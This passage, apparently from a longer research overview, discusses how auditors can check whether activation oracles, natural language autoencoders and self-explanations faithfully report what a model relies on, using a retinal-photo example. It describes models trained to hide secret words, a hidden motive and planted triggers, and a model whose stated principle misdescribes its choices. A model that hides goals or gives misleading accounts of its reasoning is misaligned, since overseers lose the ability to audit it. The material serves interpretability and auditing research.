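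Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game. Each model gives hints about a secret word without writing it, so an oracle that names the word must have got it from the activations. With a single question, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracle had never been trained on activations from models with secrets.

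That is some evidence that oracles can report more than they were trained to report. But "moon" and "gold" are ordinary words, and the base oracle had plenty of opportunity to learn how a model represents them. The oracle's answer also depends on what the user asks. Only someone who has thought of the disc can ask "Does the model rely on the shape of the disc?", and an open question such as "What does the model rely on?" tends to get whatever answer was common in training.

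An oracle can even learn to overlook something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were already hiding a word, such as "leaf". They compared three kinds of oracle on models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the game.

| The oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
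|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Probes could still find the word "leaf" in the oracle's own activations. The word was lost in the later layers, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. The effect was smaller for models that refused to give hints, which were hard for every oracle. The oracle probably learned to ignore "leaf" because the word was present throughout its training but was hardly ever part of a correct answer. An unnoticed feature would also often be present but never be part of a correct answer. If this explanation is right, training on known answers may teach a reporter to leave such features out, even when its activations contain them.

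An oracle would still be useful if its confidence showed which of its answers were likely to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this on four oracles, using 6,000 questions about secret words for each. The AUC in this table measures how well the confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words | AUC of the confidence it wrote | AUC of agreement over 20 tries |
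|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence was useless. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher confidence ratings, on average, when it was wrong. It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appeared. That should help catch random guesses, but a reporter that gave the optic disc as its reason all 20 times would also look very reliable.

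The oracles did best when they chose from a list. In free text, almost every wrong answer was a generic word such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the same oracle found the right word when it had to choose from the 20 candidates, so it had often picked up the information but did not write it. Someone looking for an unnoticed feature has no list and no labelled examples, which Torrielli and colleagues describe as both the hardest case and the most important one for auditing.

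Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, found the same limit in a tool that needs little training. The tool generates phrases that the model's activation might represent, such as "black hole", and scores each one against the activation. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten 80 to 99% of the time. When the tool had to generate the phrase itself, the rate fell to between 23 and 62%.

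### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that needs no correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether another network can rebuild the activation from it. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of a *verbaliser*, which turns an activation into text, and a *reconstructor*, which turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

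1. Run the model on some text and record the activation h at one point.
2. Have the verbaliser read h and write an explanation, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. Have the reconstructor read only the explanation and compute its best guess at h, called ĥ.
4. Adjust the verbaliser to favour explanations that lead to good guesses, and adjust the reconstructor to guess better.

The reconstruction loss L is the average squared distance between h and ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the *fraction of variance explained*:

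fraction explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's guesses give 0.15. The fraction explained is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A score of 0 means that the text was no help, and 1 means that the reconstructor rebuilt the activation perfectly.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because the model has never had to read an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus an unfinished passage and asked for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. After this initial training, the autoencoder explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. The main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

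The verbaliser and reconstructor could have developed a private code in which odd word choices or punctuation carried the information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The explanations have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another test, Anthropic trained a hidden motive into a model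 and had automated auditors look for it without access to the training data that created it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditors succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it.

### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a couplet to test whether the model's output depends on what an explanation describes. The first line ends with "had to grab it", and Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at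 the line break.

With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit succeeded about half the time. Some of the other lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is a counterfactual test, and it supports the claim that the model had planned its rhyme. But adding a direction associated with mice might make any model more likely to write "mouse", planned or not. The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, and in Opus 4.6 this changed nothing. (It did work in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.)

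A second experiment avoids the problem with the mouse. The system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference to the model, Opus gave odd numbers more often, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. However, the set-up was fragile, and the behaviour did not appear in the public version of the model.

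Both edits tested one theme in a long explanation. The rabbit explanation also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which did not appear in the prompt.

### How much of the text is invented

Such confabulations are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the text the model had read, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims repeated at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They recommend reading explanations for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

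*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations, depending on the model. In new autoencoders trained by the same method, confabulation and bad writing increased as the reconstructions improved.

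The same explanations carried enough information that a language model reading only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. One example suggests how an explanation can be informative even when its details are wrong. The source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gives it as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they are full names, and two of the surnames sound a bit like Grizzell. Perhaps that was enough to help the reconstructor.

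Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, goes further and proves that no reconstruction score can certify what a reader will learn from the text. A claim that the source text doesn't support could still be true of the activation, though a reader can't tell whether it is true or invented. For example, a model that predicts a certain king will come up later may well represent him before he is mentioned.

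### Could it report something without a name?

The autoencoder looks better suited to unnoticed features than the other methods, because nobody has to know the right answer to train it. Training rewards mentioning a feature if that helps to rebuild the activation, even if no person would have thought of it.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the age of a blogger, the period of an old book, or the native language of someone writing in English. For nearly all of the 32 ways of asking, it guessed better from the autoencoder's explanations of the model's own activations than from the text. The model had evidently picked up information that it could not use when asked directly. However, the researchers chose all three attributes, which already have everyday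 names. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so the gap may reflect the small model's weakness more than hidden concepts.

Two parts of the method keep the explanations close to ordinary English. First, the verbaliser starts with the vocabulary of Opus's summaries, which describe texts in terms that Opus can already use. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with headings lasted throughout training. Second, the main training includes a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's word choices move away from where they started (a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another). If the verbaliser invented a word for a new feature, the penalty would apply from the first use, but the reconstructor would need many examples before the word became useful.

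Removing these restraints would not solve the problem. In early runs without the summaries, some explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstructions got better. The garbled text may have contained terms for features that have no English name, but nobody could read it. The starting point also matters. Denamganaï cites an autoencoder that began with implausible claims and kept making them, yet reconstructed nearly as well.

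A verbaliser could still describe a new feature by combining old words, just as an English speaker can explain the Dutch word *gezelligheid*. No one knows how often it would do so. Neologism learning might help by adding a few unused words to the vocabulary of both networks, though someone would then have to work out what the words meant.

Some information may never appear in the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such information "unverbalizable" and give the example of a secret trigger planted in a model, which the model may be unable to describe even though other tools can detect it. Denamganaï reports a similar case in two models that answered questions containing a hint. A linear probe on the activation could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. A hint is easy to put into words, so explanations must sometimes leave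 things out for reasons other than the lack of a word for them.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest several other reasons. The information may not be in the activation at that point, the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet, or training may not reward reporting it. Their autoencoders got better at conveying a book's period early in training, then got worse while the reconstructions kept improving, probably because other details were more useful for rebuilding the activation.

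### What the missing variance could hide

If an autoencoder explains 0.7 of the variance, some of the remaining 0.3 is probably detail that would take too many words to describe, and some comes from the reconstructor's mistakes. We would also expect a feature with no name to fall in this unexplained part, because the verbaliser can't easily put it into words.

An explanation that accounts for 70% of the variance in an activation may cover much more or much less than 70% of what the model was doing. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with variances of 0.95 and 0.05, and the output depended only on the second. An explanation that captured only the first number perfectly would account for 95% of the variance but explain nothing about the output. If it captured only the second, it would include everything that affected the output, even though it accounted for just 5% of the variance.

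More generally, if e is the error in the rebuilt activation, a small error changes the output by about

g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

where each g is the output's sensitivity to one number in the activation. The fraction of variance explained depends on the size of e and ignores the g's completely. The unexplained 0.3 could therefore be harmless, or it could contain the feature that settled the answer. To find out, somebody would have to run the model on the rebuilt activation and see whether the output changed.

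Training can even fail to reward a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. Saying that it is horizontal rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and if it answers that the activation points right, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The average is also 2 with no explanation, so the verbaliser gains nothing by mentioning that the activation is horizontal. Lek and colleagues propose a different reconstructor, which models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation and can reward such statements. In their tests, it slowed the growth of confabulation and kept much of the gain in useful information.

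Nobody knows how much of its own computation a language model could describe. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from a comparison with people, who can describe an image that pops into their head but not how their brain adjusts their posture. If language models are similar, a model might use an unnoticed feature only in computations it can't describe.

All of these reporters read language models, which have a vocabulary. A retinal network has none, so it can't serve as its own verbaliser. A developer would have to connect it to a separate language model. Qwen had a similar role when it described Llama's whole activations, and it did worse than copying the label of the most similar direction. The new verbaliser would also need summaries to start from, and the people writing them would describe features they already recognise, such as optic discs and blood vessels.

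## How can an auditor tell a faithful report from a rationalisation?

Suppose a developer connects the retinal model to a language model, which reports that "female, 93%" depended on how the small veins fork. An auditor can't judge this report by how plausible it sounds, but can test for consequences that a true report should have and a false one should lack. A true report should help people predict what the retinal model will do with other photographs. The language model that wrote it should also be able to find cues that somebody has planted in other models. The report should let readers reject explanations that are nearly right, and the features it names should account for much of the retinal model's accuracy. Researchers have tried all four tests, though mostly on features that already have names.

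### Predicting the model's answers

The most direct test is to change the input and see whether someone who has read the report is better at predicting the new output. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with language models that explain their own answers:

1. Give a model a question, such as whether a patient described in a few phrases has heart disease. Record its answer and its explanation.
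2. Find another patient in the same dataset who differs in one or two characteristics. (Invented changes can produce patients who make no medical sense.)
3. Ask a second model, the observer, to predict the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Run the first model on the new patient and score both predictions.

The *normalised simulatability gain* is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

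gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

In an invented case, observers without a report correctly predict the retinal model's answers on edited photographs 60% of the time. With the report about the optic disc they reach 62%, which closes 0.02/0.40 = 5% of the gap to perfect prediction. With the report about the veins they reach 85%, which closes 62.5%. Dividing by the gap matters because a two-point gain is worth more when accuracy is already high. A rise from 96% to 98%, for example, would close half the remaining gap.

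Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five observers. Explanations helped observers predict the answers of every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. Some, but not most, of the shortfall was unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations.

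Although explanations helped on average, about 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between carrying straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It carried on, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone who believed its reasonable-sounding principle would have predicted that it would carry straight on again. Across all models, the gain was only 6% on these dilemmas, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

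To test whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and they concluded that models do have such knowledge. The drop was consistent, but an auditor should probably worry more that an outsider's explanation still provided around nine-tenths of the gain, presumably because language models have similar ideas about what goes with heart disease. A good guess therefore scores almost as well as a true report when the model uses familiar reasons. The outsider's explanation is a better baseline than no explanation, because only the gain beyond it is evidence that the reporter knows anything about this particular model.

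Tools that read activations have done worse. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would return. After the investigator renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. It could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, but none of them improved its predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did no better with the tools than without them.

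The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never connected the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Probes have the same limitation, since they can show what a model encodes but not what its output depends on. The same kinds of tool do still help auditors find secrets that developers have trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to answer yes-or-no questions about how an edit would affect their own behaviour. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

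For their main results, Karvonen and colleagues left out behaviour that shifted with trivial changes of wording, because they did not expect observers to predict it "from any property of the model a reader could currently articulate". These cases may be the closest to unnoticed features. The tools didn't help when the researchers included them either.

A true report can also fail this test. "The output depends on a pattern along the small veins that I cannot name" might be correct, but observers who can't see the pattern can't tell which photographs have more of it. Their score might stay at 62%, the same as with the false explanation about the disc, and an auditor who looked only at the score would reject both.

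One remedy is to replace the human observers with a trained detector. The reporter could mark a few hundred photographs as having a strong or weak version of its pattern, much as Schut and colleagues used example positions to teach chess concepts to another network. The auditor would train the detector on these marks and use it to predict the model's answers on edited photographs. If the detector reached 85% accuracy while people stayed at 62%, the marks would contain information that people could not use.

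A powerful detector may learn to copy the model. If the reporter marked every photograph that the model classifies as female, the detector would predict very well from a report that explained nothing. The auditor should therefore include photographs in which the marks and the model's output disagree, and train a second detector on shuffled marks for comparison. Even then, a good score would show only that the reporter is marking something the model uses, and the patient would still have no description of it.

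### Planting a cue

A report can help an auditor predict the effect of every change they think of and still leave out a cue that nobody thought to change. To test for this, the auditor can plant a cue in the training data and keep it secret from the people who use the explanations.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted one of three cues in images: a hospital's tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. In one task, networks estimated the age of bones from X-rays of hands, and the tag appeared on every image of a child before puberty. The researchers confirmed that the networks relied on a cue by adding it to other images. They counted a network as faulty if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class, and as normal if no cue switched more than 10%.

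They then compared heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Similarity, across four kinds of heat map |
|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 |

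A user who already suspected the tag could not safely use the maps to confirm that a network relied on it, because the maps for normal networks also highlighted the tag. The bottom row matters most for an unknown cue, because the user would not know to look for images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert a user in that situation. By their rule of thumb, 0.35 is only weak similarity, so some of the maps did change, but a user with one network has no normal version to compare it with. The maps were least reliable for the blurred background, the closest of the three cues to an unnoticed feature.

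Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew that the network might rely on a planted cue. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
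|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had been warned and could see the influence of named concepts rejected the faulty network. People who saw heat maps became only slightly less enthusiastic about it.

The explanations may have contained information that these people could not see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used a trained classifier instead of human users. For each of three cues, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple images. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell which explanations from the remaining 30 of each came from faulty networks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

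| Planted cue | Heat maps | Most influential training images |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 80% | 89% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 88% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 72% | 80% |

Cardozo and colleagues concluded that explanations contain substantial information about planted cues, often in a form that people can't perceive. This supports using a detector as the observer. However, their classifier learned from networks that the researchers had already sorted into faulty and normal, and every faulty network had the same cue. The cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier. An auditor looking for an unnoticed feature has no such set of sorted networks to learn from.

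Another approach doesn't require the auditor to guess the shortcut beforehand. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the moments of sound that best explained a classifier's decisions and had other models caption them. A language model then listed the recurring ideas in the captions. For a classifier meant to recognise applause, the list revealed that it relied on laughter. A person only has to notice that laughter is not applause, which is much easier than guessing the shortcut. But the captions are limited to the captioning models' vocabulary. A sound that nobody can describe would probably be captioned with the nearest familiar word, just as retinal signs of a person's sex might be labelled "optic disc".

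The strongest results so far come from tables of named variables. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 variables, such as age and blood pressure. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. The flaw made the model underestimate the risk for a small subgroup, reverse the effect of an established risk factor, or add a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could submit data for invented patients and see the predictions, but nothing else, and its instructions didn't mention planted flaws.

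GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. The script had a search procedure and a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had neither, although its answer form listed the three kinds of problem.

It also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something present in the model but very small, such as a slight step in a tree-based model. The program found no trace of the problem for 15% of all the checkable reports. An auditor who counted only the 69 successes would miss these failures.

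False alarms can be worse when an auditor relies on what a model says about itself. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor read a model's replies to questions about its hidden goals, and had to describe the model's secret quirk or conclude that it had none. When the model was an ordinary Llama-70B with no planted quirk, and the prompt forbade it to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk in only 8% of cases. The auditor typically reported a goal of keeping users engaged, which sounds plausible for almost any chatbot. Under two other prompts, the auditor was right about half the time.

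All the cues that auditors found in these studies were easy to describe. An auditor who wants to know how a reporter handles unnoticed features should also plant a cue that has no name, such as an imperceptible texture like those of Ilyas and colleagues, confined to one part of the image. The reporter should then state that the output depends on something in that area that disappears when the image is blurred. It would fail if it instead named the nearest piece of anatomy, or if it reported the same dependence in a clean model.

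### Choosing the true account among close false ones

Natural language autoencoders learn by rebuilding an activation from its description, but Denamganaï proves that a good reconstruction does not guarantee a correct description. For example, suppose that a retinal model has only two possible activations, and that the verbaliser and the reconstructor have learned to swap the names of two features.

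| What the activation encodes | Activation | Text from an ordinary pair | Text from a swapped pair | Rebuilt by either pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide forks | (1, 0) | "wide forks" | "oval disc" | (1, 0) |
| Oval disc | (0, 1) | "oval disc" | "wide forks" | (0, 1) |

Both pairs rebuild both activations perfectly. But a doctor who reads the swapped pair's text learns something false every time. More generally, let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ any consistent way of exchanging one text for another. Then

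(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the step on the right happens first. The verbaliser exchanges the texts, the reconstructor changes them back, and the reconstruction is the same as before. No score that looks only at the reconstruction can tell the two pairs apart. Paraphrasing the text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, might not expose the swap either. If "oval disc" stands for wide forks, "elongated disc" probably does too.

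A complete swap is unlikely in practice because both networks start out with ordinary English. Denamganaï also acknowledges that good reconstruction and true text might go together in the autoencoders that training actually produces. But the earlier autoencoder that started from deliberately false descriptions gives some reason to doubt this. The table compares it with an ordinary autoencoder for the same small Qwen model.

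| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after training | Claims that a judge accepted, before the main training | Claims accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The language model judge accepted about ten times as many claims from the ordinary autoencoder as from the other autoencoder. But even the ordinary autoencoder's claims got worse as its reconstructions improved. Perhaps a few true details are enough to rebuild most of an activation, since even the false descriptions usually quoted the end of the text correctly.

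Denamganaï therefore tested what a reader can learn from the explanations. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, then up to eight rivals that changed one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A judge had to pick the true account, using either the explanation or the conversation itself. The rivals sometimes gave themselves away by their wording, so Denamganaï ran the test again with evidence from an unrelated conversation and measured how much the right evidence improved on that:

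gain = (AUC − AUC with unrelated evidence) / (1 − AUC with unrelated evidence)

This has the same form as the measure that Mayne and colleagues used. For example, a judge that read the explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations had an AUC of 0.615, compared with 0.563 when it read unrelated explanations. The gain is 0.052/0.437, or 12% of the possible improvement.

| Evidence about Qwen's activation | Gain, original wording | Gain, true account reworded |
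|---|---|---|
| The conversation, read by a judge | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| The explanation, read by a judge | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The explanation, compared with each account by the reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |

The reconstructor looked slightly better than the judge until Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, so the reconstructor had mostly been responding to wording. For the other model, Gemma-3-12B, the judge gained about 25% from the explanations. An activation oracle given a general request to describe the text did no better than the autoencoder, with a gain of 19%.

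The explanations contained some information. With Qwen's, the judge reached an AUC of 0.86 when the wrong answers were accounts of other conversations. The explanations are good enough to identify a conversation but not to determine what happened in it. An explanation such as "a photograph of a retina, probably a woman's" would have the same weakness, because a reader could use it to pick out the right patient's activation without learning anything about the disc or veins.

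An auditor could check all of those accounts by reading the conversation. Denamganaï also tested whether a hint caused an answer, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. In one example, Qwen answered B without a hint and switched to D when a professor's opinion pointed to D. In the matching control, the professor's opinion pointed to B, and Qwen stayed with B. In both cases the hint names a letter and Qwen gives that letter, so an auditor needs the run without a hint to tell which answer the hint caused.

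In this test, a probe detected the hint's influence but the explanations never mentioned it. The probe's AUCs on two sets of questions were 0.72 and 0.73 for Qwen, and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. Reading the explanations (465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma) closed at most 8% of the gap. Denamganaï looked only at the point just before the answer, so explanations of other points may have mentioned the hint. Still, the explanations left out a known cause at the point where the probe detected it best.

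This part of the study also shows why such tests need careful controls. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to wrong options, while the control hints usually pointed to right ones. A reader who knew the answers could therefore score an AUC of 0.82 without any information about the model. Denamganaï removed this advantage in a second comparison, which used only cases where the hint was wrong.

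Nobody can write the true account of a feature that no one has noticed. The auditor can still write accounts that an experiment has settled, as the run without a hint did here. If blurring the small veins lowers the output and blurring the disc does not, "the output depends on detail in the small veins" is a true account, and the same sentence about the disc is a similar but false one. Including some sets in which every account is false would also be sensible, because a reader who always picks one as true, like the automated auditor that kept finding quirks in Llama, is probably not relying on the report.

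### Accounting for the accuracy

A report can be true and precise but account for very little of a model's accuracy. Auditors can estimate how much it accounts for by building a predictor from the reported features alone. In the earlier comparison, the best networks scored 47 points above guessing. The measurements from Kumejima recovered 30 of those points, or 64%, and the trained ophthalmologists recovered 34%.

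Both figures, though, compare predictions with the patients' recorded sex, not with the network's outputs. Two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of patients. To explain a particular network, an auditor has to reproduce its outputs, including its mistakes.

Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra write a formula for each of their stroke models. The formulas were very faithful, reproducing the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976 (1 would be perfect). But they had a median of 128 terms, so a doctor could hardly keep one in mind. A simpler formula with 42 terms scored 0.959.

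A formula can score this high and still miss a serious flaw. Suppose a model's outputs have a variance of 2 and a flaw lowers the output by 1 for 6% of patients. A formula that missed the flaw but was otherwise exact would be wrong about every affected patient, yet its average squared error would be only 0.06 and its R² would be 1 − 0.06/2 = 0.97.

When an input has no named variables to put into a formula, as with a photograph, auditors can remove the reported feature and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They need a comparison, because almost any damage to an input can make a model worse. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of a language model that predicts whether an immune receptor will bind to its target, using results from five scientific tools. The auditors look for a suspicious pattern in each tool's results, then blank out that type of text.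 In a separate run, they blank out an unrelated type. If performance drops sharply in the first run but stays stable in the second, they count this as evidence that the model relies on the pattern. But the deleted text may also have carried other useful information, and the model may perform poorly on any input with gaps.

Auditors can also do the reverse and keep only the reported features. The two methods can favour different reports, as in a small case constructed by Shanklin and colleagues. A model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Three reports each pick out two of the features and state how much the score would fall if any single feature were missing.

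| Features picked out | Score if only these remain | Score if these are removed | Average squared error of the stated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

If the report claims that its features are enough to support the output, features 2 and 3 are the best choice, because the score stays highest when only they remain. If it claims that the output needs its features, features 3 and 4 are best. The report that picks features 1 and 2 gets every effect exactly right, yet those two features alone barely support the output. This can happen because the features work together. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, but feature 1 is useful only when features besides feature 2 are also present.

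Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is simply wrong, because "the output depended on these features" can mean several things. The auditor has to decide which meaning the explanation uses before measuring whether it is true. They think the auditor should base this choice on what the explanation is for.

They illustrate this with US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. One proposed method divides the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with space for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.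 If the lender's record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

The patient with the retinal photograph faces a similar ambiguity. Suppose the network keeps an AUC of 0.95 when it is given only the small veins, and 0.93 when it is given everything except them. The veins are then almost enough for the prediction, but the network hardly needs them because it can use other features. Telling the patient "The output depended on your small veins" would be misleading without the second number. The X-ray networks identified race from almost any part of the image, which suggests that this kind of redundancy is common.

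Accounting can also attribute accuracy to the wrong feature. If women in the collection tend to have wider forks as well as fewer branches, a predictor that counts branches will recover some of the accuracy that the model got from forks. Comparing people with the same number of branches would reveal some of this, as Sharma's comparison of people of the same age did for glaucoma, but only for features that somebody has measured. So the auditor also has to change the branches in the photograph and check that the model's output changes accordingly.

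### An order for the tests

Planted cues are a sensible place to start, because they test the reporter and not just one of its reports. The auditor should include clean models and at least one cue that has no name. If the reporter finds flaws in clean models as readily as in faulty ones, even a convincing account of the retinal model deserves little trust.

Next, the auditor should test whether the report helps people predict the model's behaviour better than an outsider's explanation does. If a report of an unnamed pattern doesn't help people, the auditor should try a trained detector before rejecting it. A report that does help can still be vague or wrong in detail, so the auditor should then check whether readers can use it to choose between similar accounts when an experiment has already shown which one is right. Adding up how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy is best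 left until last, because there is little point in counting features the model may not use. Once the auditor knows which reported features are real, the accuracy they don't account for is an estimate of how much nobody has explained.

A reporter that passed all four tests could still be wrong about the patient who asked, because every test gives an average. In Mayne and colleagues' study, even the better models gave explanations that misled every observer about one time in sixteen. Those models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown how their results carry over to models that have one. The tests could also miss a feature that matters for only a few people, as the example of the flaw in 6% of patients shows.

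The four tests also would not establish that the feature has anything to do with being a woman, because they compare a report with a model, and the model may have learned a quirk of the data. Liu and Yang could check this for the stroke models because they had set aside data from patients who joined the trial later. GPT-6 Astra had described the unaltered models very accurately and listed 601 relationships in them that doctors would not expect. Only 11% of these relationships held in the later patients, compared with 6% for pairs of variables chosen at random.

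## What should an honest report say, and what may people demand?

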